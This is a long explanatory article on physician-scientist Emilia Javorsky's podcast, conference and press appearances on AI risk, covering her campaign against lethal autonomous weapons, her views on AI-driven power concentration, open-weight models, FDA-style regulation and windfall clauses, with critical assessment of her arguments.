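# Emilia Javorsky's podcast appearances, talks and media interviews on AI risk

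## Who Emilia Javorsky is and where she has spoken

Emilia Javorsky is a physician-scientist and medical entrepreneur who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Since 2019 she has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) on podcasts, at conferences and to journalists. Her earliest interviews were about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human making that decision. By 2024 her main subject was power concentration, in which very few people or firms gain control over money, politics, labour, attention or culture. In 2026 she spoke mostly about cancer and the promise that a future superintelligence will cure it.

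### Career

Javorsky trained in medicine and public health, then developed medical technologies. Her Future of Life Institute staff profile, *Emilia Javorsky MD, MPH*, lists over a dozen publications and several patents. She is also a scientist and mentor at the Wyss Institute, Harvard's centre for engineering inspired by biology. Earlier she was a Fulbright-Schuman scholar to the European Union, and Forbes put her on its "30 Under 30" list. In 2026 Tristan Harris interviewed her for *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, produced by the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns against harmful technology design. Harris said her past work also included clinical trials and technology startups, and Javorsky said her father had died of cancer more than a decade before.

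She came to AI from medicine. According to The Austin Chronicle's *AI Goes Mainstream at SXSW*, she began working in the field in 2018, when people she spoke to still thought the subject was science fiction. Since then she has worked in advocacy, policy and grants. Her published biographies describe no work on building AI models, so she speaks largely as an informed outsider about AI engineering, though she has direct experience of laboratories and clinics.

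By the spring of 2019 she had founded Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons, a nonprofit for education and advocacy on autonomous weapons. The organisation was only weeks or months old but had launched an open letter in which health professionals called for a ban. Javorsky and her co-authors had also published an editorial on the subject in the BMJ, a British medical journal.

Her first title at FLI may have been Director of Grants and Multistakeholder Engagements, the title given in Long Now Boston's undated profile, *Emilia Javorsky*. She was director of the Futures Program by the time of the 2024 interviews, and the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Emilia Javorsky* lists her under that title among the group's outside writers.

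### FLI and the Futures Program

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) works on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and says its purpose is to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies. It funds research, lobbies governments and runs public campaigns. It considers itself best known for the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI that researchers agreed at a conference in California in 2017. It also organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until set conditions are met. FLI therefore takes sides in the disputes that Javorsky discusses, and she speaks as one of its directors.

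The Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) aims to imagine futures in which people gain the benefits of new technology while keeping the risks down, and to work out how to reach them. It does some of this through grants. In *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*, an episode of FLI's podcast, Javorsky announced a request for proposals to fund outside groups with ideas for countering power concentration. She wanted tools and institutions that could start small and had a realistic way to grow. The program also holds public events, and in 2026 FLI listed the Pro-Human Assembly as a joint project of its futures and communications staff.

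The interviews reflect her job. Hosts ask her about desirable futures almost as often as about dangers, and the 2024 episode ends with a segment on imagining utopia.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and superintelligence

Much of what Javorsky says depends on which kind of AI she means. In everyday speech, "AI" refers to systems that differ in the range of problems they can handle and in how well they perform compared with people.

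Narrow AI is a system that engineers build and train for one kind of problem. Javorsky's example on Harris's podcast was software that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. Developers start with a large set of images in which radiologists have marked what is cancer and what is not. During training, the software adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to match the radiologists' answers as closely as possible. It can then classify images that no one has labelled. Its accuracy depends on how well the training images represent the patients it is used on, and it can't do anything outside its task, such as translate a letter.

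A narrow AI system can still be powerful. AlphaFold, a Google system, only predicts the shapes of proteins, but Gus Docker, the host of the 2024 FLI episode, called its performance at that task superhuman. Javorsky often mentions AlphaFold, and told the Austin Chronicle that it was the "poster child" for useful AI.

General-purpose AI systems are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, built to do many kinds of tasks. Their developers train them on a very large amount of text and other material instead of one curated set of examples. In the basic form of this training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and its parameters are adjusted after each error. The same model can then draft an email, write a computer program or answer a question about cell biology. Docker and Javorsky named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as developers of such models.

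Superintelligence, or ASI, would far exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual work, whereas AlphaFold outperforms people at a single task. Several AI companies have made superintelligence their goal.

Definitions of superintelligence vary widely, though. Harris defined it as AI with more intelligence and power than all of humanity combined. The Chronicle wrote of "smarter-than-human" AI, which could mean a system that outthinks one capable person. Docker spoke of artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI roughly as capable as people at most intellectual work. A prediction about what superintelligence can do may be true under one of these definitions and false under another.

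The subjects of her interviews correspond only loosely to these kinds of AI. A small drone that finds a person by face recognition needs only narrow AI. Her interview on power concentration is about general-purpose models and the few firms able to build them. The cancer interviews compare relying on superintelligence to advance medicine with using the narrow tools researchers already have.

### Appearances from 2019 to 2026

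Javorsky gave her first interview for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) at the United Nations in Geneva, where government experts were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. Ariel Conn, who was representing FLI at the meeting, recorded *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* there. The other guests were the lawyer Bonnie Docherty of Harvard and Human Rights Watch, Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty International. Javorsky discussed autonomous weapons again in May 2022 on *Warfare*, a podcast from the history broadcaster History Hit. An April 2023 episode appears to be the same recording.

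The tone changed with Javorsky's interview in the Foresight Institute's *The Future of AI, Bioengineering, and Human Empathy*, part of *Existential Hope*, a podcast series that collects positive scenarios for the future. The interview probably dates from 2023, because the next episode, *Six Hopeful Visions of the Future* (2023), draws on a workshop held earlier that year.

In March 2025 she was due to speak at South by Southwest (SXSW), the annual technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas, on a panel called "AI and Power Concentration: Building Tech to Empower Us All". The panel proposal, which may differ from the final line-up, named three other speakers: the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, the former OpenAI researcher and whistleblower Daniel Kokotajlo, and Brad Stone, the editor of Bloomberg Businessweek. The Chronicle's article appeared before the panel, and its quotations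 come from an interview with the newspaper. That October the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a video overview, *Emilia Javorsky on the Risks and Opportunities of AI* (2025).

Javorsky's 2026 interviews followed the publication of her essay on AI and cancer. An audio version, Javorsky's *AI vs Cancer* (2026), appeared in FLI's podcast feed on 16 March, and Docker's conversation with her, the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, followed four days later. Harris's podcast and IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), an interview in the magazine of a large engineers' association, came out within a week of each other that spring. All of these discuss the same essay, so any point that recurs in each of them comes from that one source. Harris also recalled that Javorsky had talked about her cancer work at SXSW earlier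 in 2026, but he did not make clear whether this was on stage or in private.

| Date | Outlet and host | Subject | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2019 | Future of Life Institute podcast, Ariel Conn | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Audio; machine-made transcript |
| May 2022 | History Hit, *Warfare* | Autonomous weapons | Audio |
| 2023 (inferred) | Foresight Institute, *Existential Hope*, Allison Duettmann and Beatrice Erkers | Hopeful futures with AI and bioengineering | Audio; full transcript |
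| 11 July 2024 | Future of Life Institute podcast, Gus Docker | AI and power concentration | Audio and video; machine-made transcript |
| Early 2025 | The Austin Chronicle | AI in public life, before SXSW | Quotations in an article |
| 10 March 2025 | SXSW panel, Hilton Austin Downtown | AI and power concentration | Proposal and press preview |
| 27 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute video | Risks and opportunities of AI | Video; no transcript alongside it |
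| 20 March 2026 | Future of Life Institute podcast, Gus Docker | AI and cancer | Audio; chapter list, no transcript alongside it |
| 30 April 2026 | Center for Humane Technology, *Your Undivided Attention*, Tristan Harris | Superintelligence and cancer | Audio; full transcript |
| 5 May 2026 | IEEE Spectrum | Superintelligence and cancer | Written interview, edited for length and clarity |

### Limits of the record

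The software-generated transcripts of the 2019 and 2024 FLI episodes contain mistakes. Javorsky appears as "Amelia Jaworski" in one and "Emilia Jaworski" in the other, Conn as "Arielle Kahn" and Docker as "Gus Dogger". The misspelt names do little harm beyond making the interviews harder to find, but other errors change the meaning. In the 2019 episode, Javorsky evidently said that people should not "cede" a decision to algorithms, but the transcript has "see".

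It can also be hard to tell who is talking. The 2019 transcript labels every turn "Speaker", and the 2024 transcript sometimes puts a question and its answer in the same paragraph. In the Future of Life Institute (FLI) episode, Conn, not Javorsky, compares the size and price of autonomous weapons with those of smartphones while going through a list of FLI's arguments, though Javorsky agrees straight afterwards. The audio is a safer source for exact quotations from these two episodes.

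Most of the people who interviewed her at length were also on her side. Conn wanted the same weapons ban that Javorsky was campaigning for. Docker introduced her as a colleague from FLI, and they used part of the episode to advertise FLI's grants. Harris told his audience that "Emilia and I are friends" and called her an ally. Duettmann and Erkers run a series whose stated aim is to encourage people to work towards a brighter future, which makes it a poor setting for challenging a guest's views.

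Some of these hosts tested her arguments. Docker asked whether open-source AI already solves the problem of concentrated power, and pressed her on whether consumers simply want what the big companies sell. Harris asked her to make the best case that AI will cure cancer before she criticised the claim. He opened the episode with brief remarks by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but none of them was there to answer her. The journalists had no such declared ties to her, but the Chronicle printed only a few sentences from her and IEEE Spectrum shortened its interview. The interviews are good evidence of what Javorsky thinks, but much weaker evidence of how well her arguments hold up against someone who disagrees.

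## Banning autonomous weapons: the interviews of 2019 and 2022

In 2019 Javorsky wanted an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons and thought governments had only months to agree on one. She gave her reasons in the Future of Life Institute's Geneva episode of April 2019. She seems to have joined remotely, since Conn introduced the next two guests as being there "in person".

### The open letter and the editorial

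Javorsky was promoting two publications aimed at health workers. One was the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2019), published on 13 March with Javorsky as its contact. The signatories objected that autonomous weapons could target groups of people anonymously, would be cheap enough for terrorists and despots, and would leave the decision to kill to algorithms. More than 70 health professionals had signed when Fox News ran *Why some scientists are calling for an international ban*, and the total later reached 276. By comparison, more than 2,400 people had signed a 2018 pledge not to help build such weapons.

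The other was *Lethal autonomous weapons*, the BMJ editorial of 25 March by Javorsky, Max Tegmark and Ira Helfand. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded FLI, and Helfand was co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. The editorial's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes remotely piloted drones, because an operator has to approve the target. The three warned that the weapons would become more lethal with use, as their software learned from more data, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for a mistaken attack.

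### The argument from medicine

Conn first asked why doctors should be involved. Javorsky replied that they had helped win the bans on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and on landmines, by showing what those weapons did to people. She acknowledged that this would be harder with autonomous weapons, because there were no victims yet. Most of the health workers she had met did not know about the debate, and they quickly became worried once she explained it.

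Javorsky next drew a comparison with medical AI. In June 2018 the American Medical Association, the main organisation of US doctors, adopted its first policy on AI, using the term "augmented" intelligence to convey that software should support a doctor's judgment without replacing it. Javorsky found it "quite absurd" that medicine insisted on human judgment in treating people while governments discussed removing it from decisions to kill them.

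The comparison works only if the reasons for keeping doctors in charge also apply in war. Javorsky and colleagues gave the practical reason that people handle ambiguity, unusual cases and weak data better than software. A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that software may eventually do this better than a frightened soldier. Javorsky also held the moral principle that no algorithm, however accurate, should decide who dies. Someone who rejects that principle for weapons is unlikely to be persuaded by a policy on medical software.

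Her third argument, taken from public health, was that prevention is easier than cure. Once a weapon is in production, she argued, companies have contracts that depend on it, lobbyists defend it and armed forces plan around it. She gave nuclear weapons as her example. She thought autonomous weapons would be even harder to get rid of, because they could be made cheaply and in large numbers.

Her own list of successful bans weakens this argument. Governments banned chemical weapons and landmines after armies had used both on a large scale, so a late ban is possible. But a late ban comes after many people have died, and it may not bind the countries that matter most. No nuclear-armed state had joined the nuclear ban treaty when she spoke.

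### Cheap weapons and targeted groups

Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need materials that are rare, expensive and hard to obtain, so Javorsky expected an arms race to make them cheap and common. They would then reach the black market and end up with criminals, terrorists and warlords. She called it unrealistic to think that armies could keep such small, cheap weapons to themselves.

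A Russian attack in July 2026 bears out part of this. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, a drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Investigators believe that a minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars chose the final target. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) noted that Nvidia, which makes the computer, does not sell it in Russia, but resellers do. The parts are therefore cheap and hard to control. But the attacker was a large state with its own arms industry, so the case is not evidence that such weapons have spread to terrorists.

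When Conn asked which argument had moved her most, Javorsky chose the weapons' ability to target groups of people at scale. A weapon could select its victims by face recognition, by where they live or by the community they belong to. As a doctor, she knew how much unintended bias medicine already contained, and these weapons could be used to discriminate deliberately. Another guest, Ray Acheson, feared that programmers would build in their own prejudices about skin colour or religious dress, and a third, Rasha Abdul Rahim, expected police forces to use the weapons on protesters.

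The attacks reported so far were cruder than this. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators think an operator sent the drone towards a site and its software then looked for objects such as propane tanks. An earlier Ukrainian test used drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The software did not choose people by who they were in either case.

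### Weapons as a test for the rest of AI

Javorsky also saw the ban as a test of whether the world could govern AI at all. If people couldn't agree that algorithms should not decide who lives or dies, she was not sure how optimistic to be about AI in medicine, self-driving cars or the courts. Conn made the same argument about teaching AI systems human values.

Weapons may be a poor test, however. A country that gives up a weapon has to worry that its rivals will keep theirs, but a health regulator setting rules for diagnostic software doesn't face that problem. Failure in Geneva is therefore weak evidence about medicine or the courts, though it is more informative about other areas where rival states fear falling behind.

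Her last argument was meant for people who like AI. She expected AI to help cure diseases and lift people out of poverty, but thought that unacceptable uses would cause a backlash strong enough to block those benefits. She therefore argued that stigmatising such uses would protect the benefits. She gave no example of a backlash doing this to another technology, and her argument is more of a warning to AI researchers than a finding.

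### The *Warfare* interview of 2022

By May 2022, when Javorsky spoke to the historian James Rogers, she no longer described autonomous weapons as a future technology. In June 2021 she had co-written "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned" for IEEE Spectrum with Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned for a ban for years. The article is listed in CHAI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

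The *Warfare* interview opens with drones used in Libya and Ukraine. The episode's published description, History Hit's *Killer Robots*, lists the spread of the weapons and the risks they pose to AI development among the topics. Javorsky had discussed those risks in 2019 in her backlash argument.

Diplomacy had moved much more slowly than weapons development. That spring, Russell (2022) counted more than a dozen countries working on advanced autonomous weapons and 30 that had declared support for a treaty against them.

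### The case against a ban

Nobody in the 2019 episode defended autonomous weapons. Military planners do, mainly on grounds of precision and safety. A machine does not shoot out of panic or revenge. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, which criticized the weapons, reported the planners' view that machines could fight with "detached precision" and reduce casualties by replacing troops.

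Anna Hehir, who by 2024 was speaking for FLI on this subject, answered both points in the Axios podcast interview *Anna Hehir*. She said algorithms could not recognise a person who raises their hands or waves a white flag. She also argued that governments start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk, so more people die overall. The second objection is more important because it would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person, whereas better software could overcome the first. However, it is a prediction about governments and is hard to test.

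Speed is another reason armies want autonomy. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on these weapons, told 80,000 Hours that the pace of war might eventually exceed what people can follow. An army that waited for human approval could then lose to one that didn't. Conn saw speed as a reason against autonomy, because people who can't keep up with the machines can't supervise them.

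Some governments say that existing law is enough. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and to avoid civilian harm that outweighs the military advantage. An army that used a weapon incapable of this would already be breaking the law. Bonnie Docherty, the lawyer in the 2019 episode, said she had heard this objection about one weapon after another for decades. Her reply was that:

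- states interpret general rules differently, and a treaty on these weapons would make the rules clearer;
- the existing law mostly covers how armies use weapons, while a treaty could also ban developing and producing them;
- a specific ban stigmatises a weapon, which influences even countries that don't join.

Her point about production is the most convincing, because a rule about use doesn't stop a country from stockpiling weapons. But a treaty would also need to define the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want to require, and Docherty acknowledged that no definition existed. She suggested criteria such as giving the operator enough information to decide and limiting how far from the operator, in time and distance, the weapon can act.

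Verification is a more serious problem for supporters of a ban. Military experts cited by the New Statesman pointed out that autonomous weapons are hard to tell apart from others. The same drone can be remotely piloted or autonomous depending on its software. Conn warned in 2019 that anyone might download such software onto a harmless drone, which also means an inspector could learn little by looking at one. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators inferred autonomy from the missing antennas, the lack of radio signals and the code on a computer that happened to be unencrypted. They needed the wreckage to do this, whereas treaty inspectors would have to identify autonomous weapons before an attack.

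None of the four guests in 2019 described a system of inspections. A treaty can have some effect without one, as the 1972 convention on biological weapons did, but the Soviet Union joined that convention and secretly kept a large weapons programme. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably work similarly, making them shameful to use and harder to buy openly but doing little to stop anyone determined to cheat.

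### Did the chance for prevention close in 2019?

Javorsky said there was "maybe a few months to a year" to act. She said the world had to agree by the end of 2019 that autonomous weapons were immoral and should never exist, or "the opportunity for prevention may be over".

No such agreement came. Hehir said the first use of an autonomous weapon was believed to have been in Libya in 2020, with a Turkish-made drone called the Kargu. Ukraine may have tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treated that report as unconfirmed and said it would be the first publicly reported case against human targets in combat, which conflicts with Hehir's account. Keaten's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed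 any battlefield use by late August 2026.

Javorsky was probably right that time was short if prevention means that no army ever uses such a weapon, but her deadline was too early if prevention means agreeing on rules before the weapons become common. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said in November 2026 that armies had used these weapons in some instances but not yet widely.

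Campaigners kept moving the deadline, which takes some force from their warning even if the danger is real. Hehir said in 2024 that "we have a window now", five years after Javorsky had said it would last a year at most. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* still maintained that states had time.

Javorsky had also predicted that a ban would become harder once the weapons existed. Support for a treaty grew instead, from the 30 countries Russell counted in 2022 to the more than 100 that Hehir claimed two years later. Part of the increase may reflect a more modest demand, since Hehir accepted that some autonomy in weapons was coming and wanted to ban only those that people can't meaningfully control and regulate the rest. But Javorsky's prediction fits the countries with the most to lose, Russia and the United States, which are both developing such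 weapons and resisted binding rules.

They could do so because the Geneva talks work by consensus, which lets any one country block a decision. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the experts' final report "significantly watered down", but noted that a record number of states now wanted to negotiate binding rules.

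The decisive meeting ended on 21 November 2026. A majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" on the last night of talks. According to Løvold, who supports a treaty, the final text commits states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief still called this a "significant achievement". Tegmark, Javorsky's co-author from 2019, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

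Hehir had already suggested avoiding the veto by taking the treaty to the UN General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority is enough. Klare (2024) reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the Assembly had set up informal talks in New York for 2025. A treaty made there would not bind Russia or the United States unless they chose to join, so its effect on them would depend on the stigma that Javorsky and Docherty were counting on in 2019.

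## AI and concentrated power: the interviews of 2023 and 2024

After the weapons interviews, Javorsky spoke about AI more broadly and hopefully. In her *Existential Hope* interview, she called for positive stories about technology. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, she pictured people using AI to improve health, engineer biology and explore space while keeping their empathy. She thought this would take practical regulation that gave many groups a say.

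In July 2024 she told Gus Docker, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, that she was "deeply techno-optimistic". She admitted that listeners might not guess it, since talk of risk attracts more attention than talk of benefits. Her own research looks for ways to make people more resistant to radiation, in the hope that they will one day live in space. She rejected the idea that a dystopian future is inevitable, because people who believe it stop trying to build anything better. She wanted to bring back the mood of the 1960s, when the Apollo missions made people excited about science in a tense period of the Cold War. (One of her examples, NASA's paintings of space colonies, actually dates from the 1970s.)

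Her optimism about AI depended on competition. She thought that most of its benefits would come from many companies trying different things, and that a monopoly or a digital dictatorship would end this.

### Money, politics, labour, attention and culture

Javorsky began with the concentration of wealth. AI companies expect the winner of their race to take most of the market, and she thought the winner could almost take over the economy. The companies also have political power, because they lobby against rules on AI as social media firms did before them.

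Her point about labour was less familiar. Employers have always depended on workers, who can bargain or leave. If AI can do the same work, a company that owns enough computer chips also owns its workforce. AI companies could also control people's attention by choosing what they see and offering AI companions that influence how they feel. Finally, if everyone relies on the same few systems, their cultures may grow more alike.

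Docker asked whether surveillance states and technology monopolies were separate dangers. Javorsky replied that they could merge, with a private company running a surveillance system across national borders.

She insisted that none of this required superintelligence and that existing technology was already taking the world in this direction. Her claim is most convincing for attention and politics, where social media companies gained great influence with much simpler software. It is weaker for labour. Today's AI can replace some workers, but workers in general would lose their bargaining power only if AI could do most jobs, which is close to the usual definition of artificial general intelligence.

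Docker also asked whether power was concentrating simply because consumers wanted what these companies sold. Javorsky answered that people were using the products, but that consumer demand could not be the cause because none of the companies yet had a viable business model.

The part about demand has held up poorly, since by late 2026 OpenAI was taking in tens of billions of dollars a year from people and businesses that used its models. But OpenAI was still spending billions of dollars a year more than it earned, so the part about the business model has held up better. These losses support her wider argument, because only companies with very rich backers can survive them.

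### Does open source solve the problem?

Docker presented open source to Javorsky as a ready-made solution to concentrated power, since no single company controls a model that anyone can download. She called it helpful but not sufficient.

She first asked what "open" meant. A developer can publish only a model's weights (its trained parameters) or also the data used to train it. In AI, "open" usually means that only the weights are published, so outsiders can run and adapt the model but can't see its training data. She recommended a paper by Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, and said that even the most radical kinds of openness would not fix the concentration of power. She called presenting open source as the solution "power washing".

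Her main reason was that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which kept small organisations out. She added that a few technology giants had become dominant even though much of the world's software was already open source.

She also doubted the motives of Meta, then the best-known company releasing open-weight models. Outside developers would improve Meta's models for free, and Meta could put their ideas into its own products. Open release also makes it harder to hold a company liable for harm.

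Docker suggested that Meta might want to drive down the price of its competitors' models. Javorsky agreed that this was possible and explained the strategy, known as "commoditizing the complement". Complements are products that people use together, such as cars and petrol. Cheaper petrol makes cars more attractive, which benefits car makers. The strategy also hurts any rival that depends on petrol sales.

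Her example was Android, the phone operating system that Google gives away. Free software made phones cheaper, which put pressure on Apple, whose system is proprietary. Cheaper phones also helped Google's main business, since more people could use its search engine and see its advertisements. Javorsky thought Meta was in a similar position. It earned its money from social networks, which AI features could improve, whereas companies such as OpenAI hoped to sell the models themselves.

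When Docker asked whether developers and consumers might benefit as well, she said "both". She said academics had also gained a great deal, especially safety researchers, who need to examine models close to the state of the art. She wanted most models to be open as long as they were safe, but said nobody could be sure that a released model was safe, and that free competitors pressured every company to move faster and cut corners.

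The case for open models is stronger than this exchange suggests. The developer pays for training, and copying the weights afterwards costs almost nothing. A university that could never train a frontier model can still run one on its own or rented computers, adapt it, and keep its data private. The developer can't raise the price or withdraw the copy. Free models also limit what other companies can charge, whatever Meta's motives. Javorsky's argument about cost shows that few organisations can make such models, but many more can use them.

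Her best reply is that users still depend on chips and data centres that large companies own, and on the developer for the next version. A developer can stop publishing at any time. The Future of Life Institute also argued in its call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, that the benefits of openness often go to whoever has the most resources.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones. That lag matters little for most everyday work, so open models limit the American companies' power over prices and access. They protect much less against the danger Javorsky feared most, in which one company gets far ahead and uses its lead to take over whole markets. China's lead in open models also makes Meta's motives less important than they were in 2024, though it leaves users depending on another small group of developers.

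Javorsky preferred to have many companies build narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, instead of a few racing to build a general one. This would lower the cost of entry, but it wouldn't guarantee that power spreads, since AlphaFold came from Google.

### Antitrust, liability and public AI

Javorsky suggested that governments could enforce antitrust law against monopolies, limit how much computing power any one organisation may use, and impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes even if the company was not careless. She argued that AI companies currently take risks and leave society to bear the consequences.

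She also suggested that governments or groups of citizens develop AI themselves, an idea known as public AI. A country might build a model on behalf of its citizens, in its national laboratories and to high safety standards. This would reduce the power of companies but could increase the state's, and FLI warned in its call of governments "tyrannising with Orwellian surveillance". Public ownership would therefore need its own checks, such as independent courts and limits on what officials may do with the system.

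Javorsky was also interested in decentralised projects. Scientists in different countries had used online organisations to fund and run research together, and the Collective Intelligence Project was designing AI tools for citizens' assemblies. She thought such projects rarely grew beyond a prototype because they lacked a company's marketing budget and staff.

### The FDA as a model for AI rules

Javorsky based her most detailed remedy on drug regulation. She told Docker that before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) existed, consumers couldn't tell a safe medicine from snake oil. The agency set a safety standard that every manufacturer had to meet. It later required products to be at least as safe as existing ones, which gave companies a reason to compete on safety.

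In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine that summer, Javorsky applied this to frontier AI. She wanted developers to prove a model was safe before releasing it, let a regulator audit it, and report any harm that appeared later.

Javorsky's account of drug regulation in the interview merges several laws. The 1906 Food and Drugs Act banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines, but according to the FDA, manufacturers did not have to submit any information before selling a drug. The 1938 Act required them to show that a drug was safe before marketing it. It followed the deaths of over 100 people from a poisonous solvent in a sulfanilamide medicine, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. Manufacturers did not have to prove that a drug works until 1962. Javorsky credited the change to a "Modernization Act", but the law of that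 name dates from 1997. She evidently meant the 1938 Act, and her essay gives the correct dates.

The "as safe or better" rule is a more serious mistake, and Javorsky repeats it in the essay. US law requires evidence that a new drug is safe and effective, which a company can often provide by comparing the drug with a placebo. The drug doesn't have to match the best one already on sale. Her description is closer to the rule for many medical devices, whose makers must show that a new device is about as safe and effective as an existing one. Without a comparison with existing products, a regulator sets a minimum standard but doesn't make each product improve on the last. Javorsky herself complains in the essay that drug companies often aim just to clear the bar with copycat products.

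AI also differs from drugs in ways that make the model hard to transfer. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) defined FDA-style regulation as compulsory testing plus the power to block a product. It works for drugs because a molecule is easy to identify, trials are hard to hide, and regulators know which harms to look for, such as liver damage. With frontier AI, the product itself is hard to define, many of the harms are unknown, and several organisations may build or modify one system. The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) called the comparison a "blunt metaphor". Its experts thought the FDA was more useful as an example of how to make companies produce information.

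Carpenter and Ezell also suggested that this kind of regulation may work best in an industry with few firms, because officials can keep track of them. This is awkward for Javorsky, who wanted more competition. She partly accepted the problem in her essay, writing that the cost of approval shuts many small companies out of drug development and makes them depend on large ones. She wanted AI rules that small firms could afford to follow, but did not explain how to write them. One answer would be to apply the rules only to the most expensive models, which small firms can't build.

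She also warned that an industry can capture its regulator. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of the 11 voting members of its advisory committee had said the study supported the drug. A congressional investigation later found that the agency had worked too closely with the manufacturer. Large AI companies would have the money to seek the same influence.

According to the commentary *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett has since said that the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The president's chief of staff soon played this down. The commentary opposes such a system partly because start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford long delays. It also notes that many AI models are in use for only 10 to 15 months, while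 a typical drug takes about 10 to 15 years to develop.

### Sharing extreme profits

A windfall clause is a company's promise to share its profits if they become enormous. In Javorsky's version, a company whose earnings reached a set share of the economy would distribute money to people around the world. Colleagues of hers were working on a "windfall trust" to handle the payments. They still had to decide whether the company, governments or an independent body should pay out the money, and how to find everyone entitled to it.

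Javorsky wanted companies to commit to the clause early because she didn't trust anyone to give up great power later. She compared the problem to *The Lord of the Rings*, in which even the best hobbit can't throw the ring into the fire. But an early promise helps only if a court can enforce it against a company that has since become extremely powerful. She said a few companies had already committed, but she named none and described their commitment as a notion rather than a plan. A company that still loses money, as OpenAI does, would have no profits to share.

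Distributing money would also not change who holds other kinds of power. A person who receives a monthly payment from an AI company still has no say in how the company behaves. Javorsky saw this gap and asked what the equivalent of a windfall clause would be for government and culture.

### Why a single culture is fragile

"As a biologist, monocultures die," Javorsky said. One disease can kill a whole field of identical plants, and she thought societies also needed variety to survive shocks. She added that one person's utopia is another's dystopia, so no single set of values could suit everyone.

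She blamed the way companies build and sell AI, training models largely on English text, adjusting them to their own ideas of acceptable speech, and releasing them into a market that Silicon Valley dominates. She had noticed that AI image generators kept producing the same vaguely futuristic style. In her essay, she wrote that this happens because a model gives the most probable answer, and so shows people the average of its data.

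That explanation is too simple, because models usually choose among several likely continuations, and a user can ask for an unusual style or a minority opinion. But most people don't change the default, so sharing one could still make their writing and opinions more alike. Javorsky also regretted that there were no systems built on very different data and values to compare with the American ones. Chinese models now offer part of that comparison, although government censorship makes them a poor example of cultural freedom.

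### What the funding call paid for

The request for proposals that Javorsky announced in the episode offered up to $4 million, a large increase for the Futures Program. The Future of Life Institute's *New $4 million grants program!* also announced the winners of two earlier rounds, who had received $15,000 each.

One of her examples was a personal AI assistant with a fiduciary duty to put its user's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. It might negotiate for the user or read the terms and conditions that people usually accept without looking. Docker asked what should happen when the user and the company behind the assistant want different things. Javorsky replied that users can't tell whose interests a recommendation serves, so someone other than the big companies should develop these assistants.

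Javorsky herself says a nonprofit can't afford to train a frontier model, so such a developer would have to rent one from a large company or adapt an open-weight one. Her plan for loyal assistants therefore relies on open models more than one would expect from her criticism of them.

FLI eventually funded 13 projects. The largest award with a published amount went to OpenMined, which received $1,661,750 (Future of Life Institute, *OpenMined Foundation*), more than three times the most FLI had expected to give a single project. OpenMined is building a prototype that lets news organisations and other data owners keep their material on their own computers and charge AI companies for each query. The Future of Life Institute's *CalMatters* (2025) records a $350,000 award for journalists to investigate who controls AI and to track the industry's lobbying and campaign donations.

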